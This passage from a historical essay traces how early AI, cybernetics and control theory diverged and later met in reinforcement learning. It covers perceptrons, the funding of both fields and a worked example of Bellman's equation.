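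Minsky also knew the engineering versions. He described hill-climbing, in which a machine changes each of its settings slightly, measures which direction improves the result, and moves that way. He noted that engineers had studied many such systems as "adaptive" or "self-optimizing" servomechanisms, which are feedback devices that tune themselves. The effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings, which is a great advantage. But on difficult problems, most small changes have no effect, and a few have a large one. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. R. M. Friedberg had tried to make a machine learn to write programs by rewarding single instructions, and on some very simple problems it took about a thousand times longer than chance would have.

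In the same paper, Minsky praised Ashby for an excellent discussion of the search problem. He was less impressed by "ultrastability", Ashby's term for what the homeostat does, which seemed to him little more than searching "until something stops it".

A simple regulator has one number for its error and one kind of response. In GPS, the state is a structured description that can differ from the goal in several ways, so the program has to select which difference to work on and which operator to use. GPS also works on a description before anyone acts, so it can drop a failed line of reasoning and go back, whereas a ship that has turned the wrong way has already lost time.

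The new method also did not raise the problems that control engineers studied. Nothing outside GPS changes the formulas while it works on them, so there are no disturbances to correct or measurements that go out of date, and gain and delay play no part. Programs like GPS can run forever or run out of memory, but they cannot overshoot as a badly tuned autopilot does. Whatever the field was called, someone could therefore do good work on such programs for years without learning when a feedback loop becomes unstable.

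Feedback reappears when a machine carries out its plan. Minsky sketched a general planning procedure that forms a plan, tries the first step, continues if the step succeeds, and changes the plan if it fails. If a step is too hard, the procedure treats it as a new problem and plans for it in the same way.

### Teddington, 1958

In November 1958, the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London, held a symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes. McCarthy, Minsky and Selfridge gave papers, and so did McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist who was building networks that learn, also spoke. Two years after Dartmouth, advocates of symbolic programs and leading cyberneticists were still presenting their work to one another.

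McCarthy made his case for logic there, in a paper called "Programs with Common Sense". It proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce what to do. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. From statements about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about when one can walk or drive, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive. Its advantage was that a person could improve it just by telling it something. McCarthy thought that before a program could learn something, it had to be capable of being told it. This developed his 1955 view that trial and error belongs at the level of language.

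The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the meeting that even planning a trip to the airport requires many more premises than McCarthy had written down. This was a good objection, because the example works only after a person has picked out the few facts that matter. A homing torpedo does not have this difficulty, but it also cannot use a fact that someone tells it.

Selfridge's work does not fit neatly into either camp. He took part in the Dartmouth workshop, but his model, Pandemonium, is much closer to a neural network than to GPS. Its units, called "demons", each check for a pattern in the activity of other units and send a stronger signal the better the match. A decision demon at the top picks the strongest signal. Minsky worked out how a network of this kind could learn its weights from experience.

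Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, remembered the years up to the early 1960s as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". He wrote that everyone who worked on mechanical approaches to the mind knew the others' work and went to the same conferences. The Teddington meeting supports his account, though the people who attended it did not necessarily agree on much.

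### Learning in Minsky's survey

Minsky's 1961 paper shows how the division looked to someone who knew both sides. He divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, but he doubted that gradual, statistical learning should have a central role. He thought a more intelligent machine should often be able to learn something definite from one experience, such as that it should reject a hypothesis.

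Minsky's main reason was what he called the credit-assignment problem. If a machine makes a million decisions during a chess game and then wins, it has to work out which of them deserve the credit. If each decision gets a millionth of the credit, the machine learns almost nothing. Minsky had the impression that many people who worked on random neural nets did not see this problem as urgent.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a partial answer. It evaluated a position directly, then evaluated it again by looking several moves ahead. The difference between the two values, "Delta", served as an error signal, so the program could learn at every move without waiting for the end of the game. This was also feedback, but it corrected the program's own predictions.

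Minsky also considered a machine that learns which signals tend to come before a reward and treats those signals as rewards. Such a machine could become independent of its trainer, but he warned that its values might drift and that its internal positive feedback would need stabilising. So in 1961 a leading advocate of AI was still using the vocabulary of feedback, and he used it to describe how a machine's goals could go wrong.

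He dealt with neural nets mostly in a footnote. Researchers working on nets, he wrote, studied how far a machine could get with little built in, whereas those working on "artificial intelligence" used everything people knew to build the most powerful system they could. He expected that nets would "never threaten to compete" as problem solvers, though he thought they might supply useful components. That forecast was wrong, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks.

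### Newell's list of oppositions

In his 1982 history, Newell listed the either-or questions that had divided people in and around the field. He gave each one dates and a main effect, and put four of them at the centre of the separation:

| Opposition | Dates | Effect, according to Newell |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic versus continuous systems | 1955 onward | Splits AI from cybernetics |
| Psychology versus neurophysiology | 1955–65 | Splits AI from cybernetics |
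| Problem-solving versus recognition | 1955–65 | Splits AI from pattern recognition |
| Performance versus learning | 1955–65 | Splits AI from pattern recognition |

Pattern recognition is the study of how machines classify things such as printed letters or speech sounds. Newell thought it and AI should have formed a single field.

He gave most weight to the choice between symbolic and continuous systems. A scientist who describes the mind with differential equations and one who describes it with programs can hardly compare their theories, and they develop different intuitions about which problems matter. The other choices tended to follow from this one. Continuous systems suited recognition and learning, and were an obvious way to model the brain. Programs suited puzzles and proofs, which psychologists could study by watching people solve them. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*,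 Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) offered their theory as psychology and said it should predict how a person would perform on a given task.

These preferences then shaped how universities were organised. People who worked with continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, and people who worked with programs ended up in computer science. Newell considered the separation essentially complete by 1965, although he could name no event that marked it. In 1971 the main international AI conference stopped taking papers on pure pattern recognition, which he saw as confirming a separation that already existed.

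Newell also explained why work on the on-off neurons of McCulloch and Pitts, which were neither continuous nor symbolic in his sense, had all but disappeared by the mid-1960s. The obvious next step with networks of logical elements was to build a computer out of them and program it. Critics had also persuaded even the engineers that real nerves were too complex for such a model.

Newell warned readers to beware of his account, since he was "not just a participant but a partisan". He called his dates highly approximate and admitted that it was generally illegitimate to speak of an issue as causing anything. He also seems plainly unfair in writing that cybernetics did not concern itself with problem-solving at all, since Ashby had spoken about search at Dartmouth and Minsky had praised his treatment of it.

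Newell claimed that early AI looked to psychology and ignored biology. He cited two anthologies, one edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman in 1963 and the other by Minsky in 1968, and they give his claim some support. Feigenbaum and Feldman used a separate label, "neural cybernetics", for attempts to get intelligence from networks of simple elements, and they treated this approach as a rival to the work they favoured.

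### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's perceptron was the best-known product of the rival approach. It had a grid of sensors called the retina, a layer of fixed detectors that each took input from some of the sensors, and an output unit. The output unit multiplied each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and fired if the sum exceeded a threshold.

Rosenblatt thought it would be hard to specify intelligent behaviour in advance, so he preferred to build or simulate a physical system and then study what it could learn to do. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) quotes him as claiming by 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Simon had announced, just as extravagantly, that the world now contained machines that think, learn and create.

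In its best-known form, the learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, each active input gains weight. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, each active input loses weight. With x for an input (1 if active, 0 if not), w for its weight, d for the right answer and y for the answer given, the rule is:

new w = w + (d − y)·x

The rule can adjust the threshold in a similar way. The term d − y is an error, so the perceptron learns by feedback. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some setting of the weights and threshold gives all the right answers, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

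For some tasks, no such setting exists. Take two inputs, and let the unit fire if exactly one of them is active, a task known as "exclusive or". Start both weights at 0 and, to keep things simple, hold the threshold at 0.5:

| Inputs | Should it fire? | Weighted sum | Does it fire? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | No | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 0 | No | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 0 | No | 1, 1 |
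| 1, 1 | No | 2 | Yes | 0, 0 |

After one round the weights return to their starting values, so the cycle repeats forever. If the task were ordinary "or", the last answer would have been right, and the unit would have kept the weights 1 and 1, which solve it.

A different threshold θ would not help, whatever the weights w₁ and w₂. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for each input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ, and w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. But it must stay silent when both inputs are active, so w₁ + w₂ can be at most θ. The sum can be greater than 2θ and at most θ only if θ is negative, which the first condition rules out.

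### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Both had worked on such machines for years, and they had met at a conference where their papers overlapped. They asked which patterns a perceptron could recognise if each detector received input from only part of the retina.

One of their examples was parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even. For two points, this is the "exclusive or" problem. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot compute parity unless at least one detector sees every point on the retina. Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, also becomes very demanding to compute as the retina grows. But in an essay for Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Papert recalled that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about things perceptrons can do, and that a small one can easily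 tell triangles from squares.

The theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights, but many readers wrongly took them to show that neural networks in general had no future. Three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can compute "exclusive or": one fires for A without B, one fires for B without A, and the third fires if either of the others does. Learning such an arrangement was difficult because of Minsky's credit-assignment problem, which here means working out which of the units between the input and the output should change when the output is wrong.

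Minsky and Papert encouraged the wrong inference. They gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers was sterile, although they called the question an important research problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the mathematical part of the book ignored Rosenblatt's own chapters on multilayer machines. Papert later conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were the heart of the approach.

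By the mid-1980s, a layered network had learned "exclusive or" from examples. It took 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, which Papert thought slow enough to question whether such methods would work on problems of realistic size. They have since worked on such problems in much larger networks.

### Did the book kill the perceptron?

Papert retold the popular history as a version of Snow White. Cybernetics has two daughters, a natural one who models the brain with networks and an artificial one who uses computer programs. They get on well until the Defense Department's research agency appears as a rich new monarch. The artificial sister wants the money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. Papert was making fun of the story, but he admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to a feeling that money and effort were being wasted on perceptrons.

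Dreyfus and Dreyfus take the charge more seriously. They say drafts of the book began circulating in about 1965 from a laboratory competing with the perceptron projects for support. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were left, and Rosenblatt was having trouble getting funded or published. They call the attack the proximal cause and look for a deeper one in a philosophical preference for breaking knowledge into simple elements. They were not neutral either, since Hubert Dreyfus was a prominent critic of symbolic AI.

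The book cannot have started the separation. Minsky had dismissed nets as competitors in print eight years earlier, and according to Newell the two fields had parted by 1965. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. They were opponents of the approach, but if they were even roughly right, sponsors had reasons apart from the book to lose interest. The drafts may well have hastened the loss of funding after 1965. Yearly grant records would be better evidence on this than participants' memories.

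Disappointing results alone do not explain why one side lost so much more than the other. In 1972 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed programs like those of Simon and Minsky and reached a similar conclusion, blaming the explosive growth in the number of combinations as problems get larger. At Dartmouth, Trenchard More had recorded the same complaint about Ashby's homeostat. Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right that both approaches had unsolved problems and that it was too early to give up on either.

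The two accounts also disagree about where symbolic AI and network research came from. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace symbolic AI to Descartes, Leibniz and modern logic, and network research to Hebb's theory of how connections between neurons strengthen. Papert traces both to cybernetics. His version fits the documents of the 1940s and 1950s better, since McCulloch and Pitts had used modern logic to describe neurons, and GPS has an error-correcting loop at its centre. On that reading, the quarrel over perceptrons was partly between two descendants of cybernetics, neither of which was control theory.

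## The decline of cybernetics, 1952 to 1976

In 1969, when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, "cybernetics" was still a fashionable word. By the end of 1976, the leading American laboratory in the subject had closed and its founder had retired. People have blamed the decline on a personal quarrel, the deaths of the founders, a subject too vague to teach, the success of neighbouring fields, a turn towards philosophy, and problems with funding. Some of these explanations fit the dates much better than others.

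### When the word declined

A textbook on neural networks by Ian Goodfellow and others tracked how often the word "cybernetics" appears in books scanned by Google. The curve, reproduced in *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), starts in the 1940s, peaks before 1970 and then slowly falls. According to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, cited in the introduction to *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, the term seemed to have dropped out of public discussion by the 1970s.

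The 2023 review looked for the same wave in Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and did not find it. In April 2020, a search for words beginning with "cyberneti" returned 7,962 papers, and the number per year had kept rising. Within computer science there were 3,555 papers, with a peak in 2007 and only a small bump in 1980. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the textbook, saw these results and replied that the later surge had little to do with neural networks.

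Both counts can be right, because Google's is the word's share of all printed words, while the other is a raw number of papers. If papers on cybernetics triple while the whole literature grows ninefold, their share falls to a third of what it was. The share is the better guide to a field's standing, though Google's books also include popular ones, so part of the peak may reflect fashion.

Neither count includes work that used the same ideas under another name. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper is missing from the Web of Science results because Wiener had not yet introduced the word. Work by an engineer who designed feedback loops throughout the 1970s without calling them cybernetics would be missing too. The counts therefore track only the use of the name, which they show declining from around 1970.

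| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Wiener breaks with McCulloch's group |
| 1953 | The Macy conferences end |
| 1957 | Von Neumann dies |
| 1958 | Heinz von Foerster founds the Biological Computer Laboratory |
| 1962 | The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opens a computing office |
| 1964 | Wiener dies; a group in Washington founds the American Society for Cybernetics |
| 1969 | McCulloch and Pitts die; Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment |
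| 1972 | Ashby dies |
| 1974 | Von Foerster introduces "second-order cybernetics" |
| 1976 | Von Foerster retires and his laboratory closes |

### The quarrel and the deaths

Wiener cut off contact with McCulloch, Pitts and their circle around the beginning of 1952, the year McCulloch moved to MIT. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's 2005 biography of Wiener traces the break to his wife, who told him that young men in McCulloch's group had seduced their daughter. The biographers considered the accusation false. Their account relies on people's memories from about half a century after the events, but no rival explanation is as specific.

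The quarrel between Wiener and McCulloch ended the collaboration that had done most to connect feedback with the logic of neurons. But it came too early to explain the decline of the field, because use of the word "cybernetics" kept growing for more than a decade afterwards. The two lines of work had also failed to merge at the Macy conferences, when the two men were still friends. At most, the quarrel removed the best chance of a joint research programme.

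The deaths of leading cyberneticians fit the dates of the decline better. Von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch, Pitts and Ashby all died between 1957 and 1972, whereas McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were all still working in 1976. Most fields outlive their founders because universities appoint successors, but in cybernetics they usually did not, according to Umpleby (2008) in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*. A few American universities set up programmes, and most of these closed when the founder retired or died. Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois, where von Foerster had his laboratory, and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, so he knew these programmes first-hand and had reason to regret their loss.

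### A subject without limits

Universities may have hesitated because it was hard to say what a department of cybernetics would teach. Definitions ranged from a general theory of regulation to "the art of constructing defensible metaphors". In 1969 the president of the International Association of Cybernetics complained that the more people talked about the subject, the less they agreed on what it was. The meanings he listed included automation, communication theory and a philosophy that explained the mysteries of life. The Web of Science search found 31 papers on cybernetics in music, 27 in religion and 21 in law.

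Umpleby blames the universities as well. He thinks that established disciplines often see a field that crosses their boundaries as a threat, and that people who came to the meetings on cybernetics stayed in their home departments. He also concedes that cyberneticists never agreed on fundamentals. He cites a dissertation by Eric Dent, who identified eight ways in which the systems sciences departed from classical science, such as circular causation and attention to the observer. Each subfield adopted its own selection of the eight and developed its own language and methods. (Eight such choices allow 255 different selections.)

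Margaret Mead had hoped for a common language in which people from different disciplines could work together on human problems. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the American Society for Cybernetics at its first conference in the late 1960s.

The fragments often did well. Umpleby sorts the original group's work into four traditions:

| Originators | What their cybernetics became | Main organisations |
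|---|---|---|
| Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Wiener | Part of electrical engineering | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
| McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Bateson and Mead | Work on families, organisations and societies | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

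The table separates the traditions too neatly. Turing worked out his theory of computation in 1936, before anyone spoke of cybernetics, and McCulloch's work on neurons also fed into AI and neuroscience. But the table does show that the traditions differed in standing. The first two joined large professions with their own departments and employers, and their members no longer needed the word "cybernetics", while the other two kept the word and had little else to hold them together.

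Neighbouring fields had also organised earlier than cybernetics. Information theory and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, grew out of some of the same wartime problems, and both had professional bodies in the United States by the early 1950s. The American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference.

Cybernetics lost another part of its subject when digital computers replaced analog ones. Until about 1970, Newell recalled, most experts treated the two kinds of machine as equals. Digital machines then became fast and cheap enough to replace analog ones. The Fast Fourier Transform, a new method for computing the frequencies in a signal, also let them take over signal processing, which had been done mainly on analog machines. Newell thought AI lost a way of thinking as a result. Von Neumann's last lectures had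 started from the contrast between analog and digital and asked what kind of machine the brain was, and Newell doubted that many young AI researchers had read them.

The central claim of cybernetics, that machines can have purposes, kept its credibility as the field declined. Newell held that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had settled the question in 1943, at least for people who went on to work in AI, and that the later American demise of cybernetics had "nothing whatsoever to do with any change of opinion" about it. In his view, AI supplied more examples of purposive machines but no new kind of argument. Newell's account is easier to believe because he was a partisan of symbolic AI and was giving credit to the rival field.

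### ARPA and Licklider

Cybernetics had no patron comparable to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up in 1958. According to McCarthy's review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, the essay collection edited by Bloomfield, AI gained ARPA's support through the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. Around 1960, Licklider pointed out that the military was building large command and control systems without funding the basic science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office and a budget for that science if he would run it. He and his successors counted AI as part of that science.

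McCarthy called this good fortune, because ARPA had new money when he and his colleagues were ready to ask for it. The agency barely consulted the scientific establishment. He thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its pioneers had needed to persuade the physicists, biologists, psychologists and electrical engineers who advised the National Science Foundation. Cybernetics needed the goodwill of many disciplines at once, which put it at a disadvantage when seeking money from such committees.

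The sums were large by the standards of the 1950s. The Rockefeller Foundation had given $7,500 for the Dartmouth summer. ARPA's first grant to MIT, in 1963, is usually given as about $2.2 million, nearly 300 times as much, followed by about $3 million a year into the 1970s. AI received only part of this money, which paid for all of Project MAC, including both Minsky's AI group and work on ways for many people to share one computer. ARPA also supported Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh and McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford.

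In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, Skinner (2012) calls this funding a "game-changing windfall". ARPA also let researchers choose their own problems, which Skinner thinks mattered as much as the amount of money. Skinner openly admires AI, but McCarthy, who received some of the money, gives much the same account.

It is less clear that ARPA chose AI over cybernetics. Command and control was at least as easy for a cyberneticist to claim as a subject as it was for a programmer. Licklider also knew the field, and had been a guest at the 1950 Macy conference. But his office was for computing, and by the early 1960s the people with the most ambitious plans for digital computers mostly did not call their subject cybernetics.

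### The end of the Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, had edited the proceedings of the later Macy conferences. After a sabbatical year with Rosenblueth and McCulloch, he founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. Ashby joined him from England after a conference on self-organising systems at Illinois in 1961. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela visited frequently. Umpleby considers the laboratory the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s.

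The laboratory depended on government money, including military research contracts. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function. Umpleby describes the amendment as an attempt to calm campus protests against the Vietnam War and says it cut off the laboratory's funds. Von Foerster retired in 1976 and moved to California, and the laboratory did not continue after he left.

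AI suffered from the same change in policy. Skinner treats the Mansfield Amendment as part of a crisis in AI funding, and describes how doubts about defence spending after Vietnam put pressure on the field's funding. George Heilmeier, who ran ARPA in the mid-1970s, pressed AI researchers for applications while helping them deal with the Pentagon. AI still had several large laboratories and a generation of professors in post afterwards, whereas cybernetics had relied heavily on a single centre, run by a man close to retirement.

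### "Ruthlessly defunded"

A harsher account of how cybernetics lost its funding has become popular. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, use it to explain why machine learning took so long to return to ideas about feedback. They quote a passage saying that by the mid-1960s the proponents of symbolic AI had gained control of national funding channels and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research", and that this effectively wiped out work on neural networks, self-organising systems and adaptive machines.

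The words come from Cariani (2010), *On the Importance of Being Emergent*, in the journal Constructivist Foundations. The article is apparently a review of *Emergence and Embodiment*, a collection of essays on later cybernetics, since the book's publisher quotes Cariani's praise from the same journal. He cites histories of AI for the sentence about the Dartmouth and Macy meetings, but gives no reference or figure for the defunding. He says he witnessed the quarrels among cyberneticists in later decades, which does not make him a witness to the funding decisions of the 1960s.

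Rodemann and Bailie repeat Cariani's claim but add no figures of their own, so they do not add to the evidence for it. Their history is also questionable elsewhere. They date the Macy meetings from 1941 to 1960 instead of 1946 to 1953. They also write that AI went on to concentrate on pattern recognition from data, although Newell recalled that the main AI conference turned away papers on pure pattern recognition in 1971. Their mathematics does not depend on any of this history.

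The known facts about funding do not fit the claim well. Von Foerster's laboratory was productive in the late 1960s, after the supposed defunding, and Umpleby says Congress, not rival researchers, cut off its money. The National Science Foundation also gave the American Society for Cybernetics a grant, which must have come in 1964 or later, to help start its journal. ARPA's computing money was new, so AI could receive it without anyone taking it from cybernetics.

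Symbolic AI researchers did not run ARPA's computing office either. Licklider was a psychologist, and the next three directors, Ivan Sutherland, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts, were known for computer graphics and networks. They knew Minsky and McCarthy well and may have taken their advice about whom to support. Such informal influence could have kept cyberneticists from getting ARPA funding without anyone cutting a budget.

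Cariani's claim is strongest for neural networks, which had lost most of their support by 1970. Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which Papert said of the attack on perceptrons that "Money was at stake." This is evidence of a motive to compete for funds, but it does not show that Minsky and Papert controlled the funds or that sponsors acted on their advice.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI found a generous patron and cybernetics did not, which is weaker than Cariani's claim. Grant applications, referees' reports and the agencies' own memoranda could still change this conclusion, especially if they showed that ARPA turned down cyberneticists on the advice of AI researchers. McCarthy recommended such documents to historians as an important and neglected source.

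### Cybernetics turns to the observer

At a 1974 meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics in Philadelphia, von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics". He defined first-order cybernetics as the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the study of observing systems. A first-order cyberneticist asks how a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. A second-order cyberneticist also studies the person describing the thermostat, and asks why that person chose to treat the device and the room as the system and whose purpose the 20 degrees serves.

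The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour involved an observer, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went on to study the behaviour and not the observer. Von Foerster and his colleagues studied the observer. They argued that people construct their knowledge instead of receiving a picture of reality. This view, known as constructivism, markedly influenced family therapy in the late 1970s.

Second-order cybernetics came too late to have started the decline. Use of the word "cybernetics" had peaked by 1974, and von Foerster's laboratory had already lost its funding. Second-order cybernetics may well have made a recovery harder, because the society was moving towards biology and the social sciences while engineers were still using the older ideas. In the early 1970s the society fell out with the publisher of its journal and lost in arbitration. The journal carried on without the society and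 published mainly engineering.

The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, when a quarrel among its officers led to a rival association that lasted a few years. After the two reunited, the society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred, which Umpleby attributes to the decision.

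### The Soviet Union and Britain

Cybernetics developed very differently in the Soviet Union. An official philosophical dictionary of 1954 called it a pseudoscience and an ideological weapon of imperialist reactionaries. Opinion changed within a few years, and in 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under the engineer and admiral Aksel Berg. Some officials hoped cybernetics would supply the theory they needed to run a planned economy, and the government funded it generously. The term came to cover computing, automatic control, mathematical economics and machine translation, along with much of what Americans called artificial intelligence.

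This arrangement led to a theory that became a foundation of machine learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two students of the cyberneticist Alexander Lerner, worked out when a machine's error on its training examples is a reliable guide to its error on new ones. According to Rodemann and Bailie, the statistics division of the Academy's proceedings declined Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1968 paper, and the control sciences division published it.

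The Soviet case counts against the idea that breadth alone ruined cybernetics. Soviet cybernetics was at least as broad as the American version, and it prospered because the state funded it. But official favour also gave researchers a reason to call their existing work cybernetics, so the field's success there is weak evidence that its ideas had more influence.

Soviet spending helped cybernetics in the United States for a while. After talk of a "missile gap" in the 1960 election, people in Washington began to speak of a "cybernetics gap". The group that founded the American Society for Cybernetics grew out of a luncheon club whose members included people from the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and the computer maker Univac. Fear of falling behind led to a society and a journal, but not to funding on the scale of ARPA's support for computing.

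Cybernetics declined in Britain even though AI there had no funder like ARPA. The Ratio Club, a dining club of young psychiatrists, physiologists, mathematicians and engineers that included Ashby and Walter, stopped meeting in 1958. McCarthy wrote that European AI lived on "crumbs" from the established sciences, and that its laboratories were often run by older people who had made their names in other fields. He also thought Lighthill's report had started one of the periods of scarce funding for British AI. In a televised debate, he asked Lighthill why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100. Lighthill replied that the physicists should give up on turbulence, but the BBC did not broadcast his answer.

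So AI could hardly have deprived British cybernetics of resources, but the field's researchers dispersed anyway. Ashby had left for Illinois, and Pask worked with architects and theatre people as well as scientists. Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to management. His best-known project was a system for running Chile's nationalised industries under President Allende, which ended with the military coup of 1973.

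## Control theory and AI as separate fields, and their meeting in reinforcement learning

The decline of cybernetics did little harm to control engineers. For about thirty years after the Dartmouth workshop, they and AI researchers worked on overlapping problems with little contact. The two groups met again in reinforcement learning, in which a machine uses the numerical reward it receives after acting to learn which actions to choose.

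### Departments and meetings

Newell, writing from the AI side, placed the researchers who worked on continuous systems in electrical engineering and the AI researchers in computer science. Varshney (2018), an electrical engineer, describes the same division from the other side in *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher*. His grandfather came from India to the University of Illinois to study control theory in the years just after the Dartmouth workshop, and his father became a professor of electrical engineering. Control theorists, information theorists and signal processing researchers met at conferences such as Allerton and the Conference on Decision and Control, where they had no dealings with AI researchers.

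A decision against papers on pure pattern recognition was reportedly made at the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London in 1971. The evidence is Newell's recollection eleven years later. Varshney's account quotes Newell, so it adds no independent evidence. Counting the pattern recognition papers in the proceedings before and after 1971 would be a better test. Researchers in the excluded subjects founded their own conferences, including the one on neural information processing systems now called NeurIPS.

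AI researchers also stood apart within computer science. Most computer scientists in the 1950s saw the computer as a machine for working with numbers and measured a computation by how many multiplications it needed. Newell remembered AI researchers being proud that their programs contained no multiplications. A program that steers a rocket consists largely of multiplications, so this attitude also separated them from control engineers.

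Operations research also separated from AI. Simon, who had worked in both fields, wrote in 1987 that people had at first applied the tools of both side by side to management problems. After about 1960 the fields "went their separate ways", and new generations in each knew little of the other's techniques. For a short time, some AI researchers had called their subject "heuristic programming", a name Newell thought partly echoed linear and dynamic programming, two methods of operations research.

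Like Newell, Alan Willsky, a leading researcher on control and estimation, found the division odd. In a 1982 passage that Varshney quotes, he described "a natural marriage" between AI and his own subject. He thought AI researchers knew how to break an enormous problem into smaller ones, and control theorists knew how to solve small, precisely specified problems and measure how good the solution was.

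### Russell and Norvig's explanation

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* asks why AI and control theory are separate fields when their founders were so close. The separation is harder to explain because modern control theorists try to design systems that maximise an objective over time, which the textbook says roughly matches its own view of AI. Its answer, partly reproduced in *Control theory and cybernetics as the Foundamental* (2017), is that each field's mathematics was closely tied to its problems. Brain Dump's *Control Theory*, a set of reader's notes, summarises the rest of the answer: control theorists relied on calculus and matrix algebra, and people founded AI partly to escape the limits they saw in those tools.

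Calculus and matrix algebra work best when a fixed list of smoothly varying numbers describes the system, such as an aircraft's height, speed and angle. Sentences and proofs have no fixed length, and adding the word "not" to a statement in either reverses its meaning. Someone who wanted a machine to handle them in 1955 had good reason to look for other tools.

The textbook's second explanation, which a reader has copied out on Douban, is that AI researchers wanted from the start to duplicate human faculties such as creativity, self-improvement and language, which control theory, operations research and decision theory did not address. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 supports this, since it lists all three among its topics. The passage adds that only AI is clearly a branch of computer science, and that only AI researchers tried to build machines that work on their own in complex, changing environments.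 The last claim is doubtful for the early years, when homing torpedoes worked on their own in a changing environment and the AI program Logic Theorist worked on fixed formulas.

The founders of AI could follow the mathematics of control theory, but they chose problems for which it was little use. McCarthy and Minsky had doctorates in mathematics, and Minsky's 1961 survey discussed the engineers' self-tuning feedback devices. Their students trained in departments that did not require that mathematics, so ignorance explains the students' neglect of it much better than the founders'.

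### One problem in two vocabularies

When the two fields did work on the same problem, they used different words for it:

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| State | State |
| Control, or input | Action |
| Cost, to be kept low | Reward, to be made high |
| Control law | Policy |
| Plant, or system | Environment |
| Cost-to-go | Value |

In the last row, a state's cost-to-go is the total cost from that state onward, and its value is the total reward from that state onward.

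The shared problem belongs to optimal control, the branch of control theory concerned with finding the best way to run a system over time. The name dates from the late 1950s, according to Sutton and Barto's history of reinforcement learning, reposted in *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020). In the mid-1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman and others developed one approach to the problem by extending a nineteenth-century theory of Hamilton and Jacobi.

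A very small example shows how Bellman's method works. Let x be a system's distance from its target and u the push that a controller gives it:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows as the system gets further from its target (x) and as the controller pushes harder (u). The controller should minimize the total penalty over all future steps.

Bellman's idea was to define V(x) as the lowest total cost that anyone can achieve from x. The next step costs x² + u² and leaves the system at x + u, from where the lowest total is V(x + u). Therefore

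V(x) = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + V(x + u)]

This is Bellman's equation for the problem. If the starting distance doubles, every push in the best plan doubles and every cost quadruples, so V(x) must have the form p·x². The bracket is then x² + u² + p(x + u)². It is lowest where its slope in u is zero:

2u + 2p(x + u) = 0, which gives u = −p/(1 + p)·x

Putting this u back into the equation gives p = 1 + p/(1 + p), or

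p² = p + 1

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so p is the positive solution, 1.618, which is the golden ratio. The best action is u = −0.618x.

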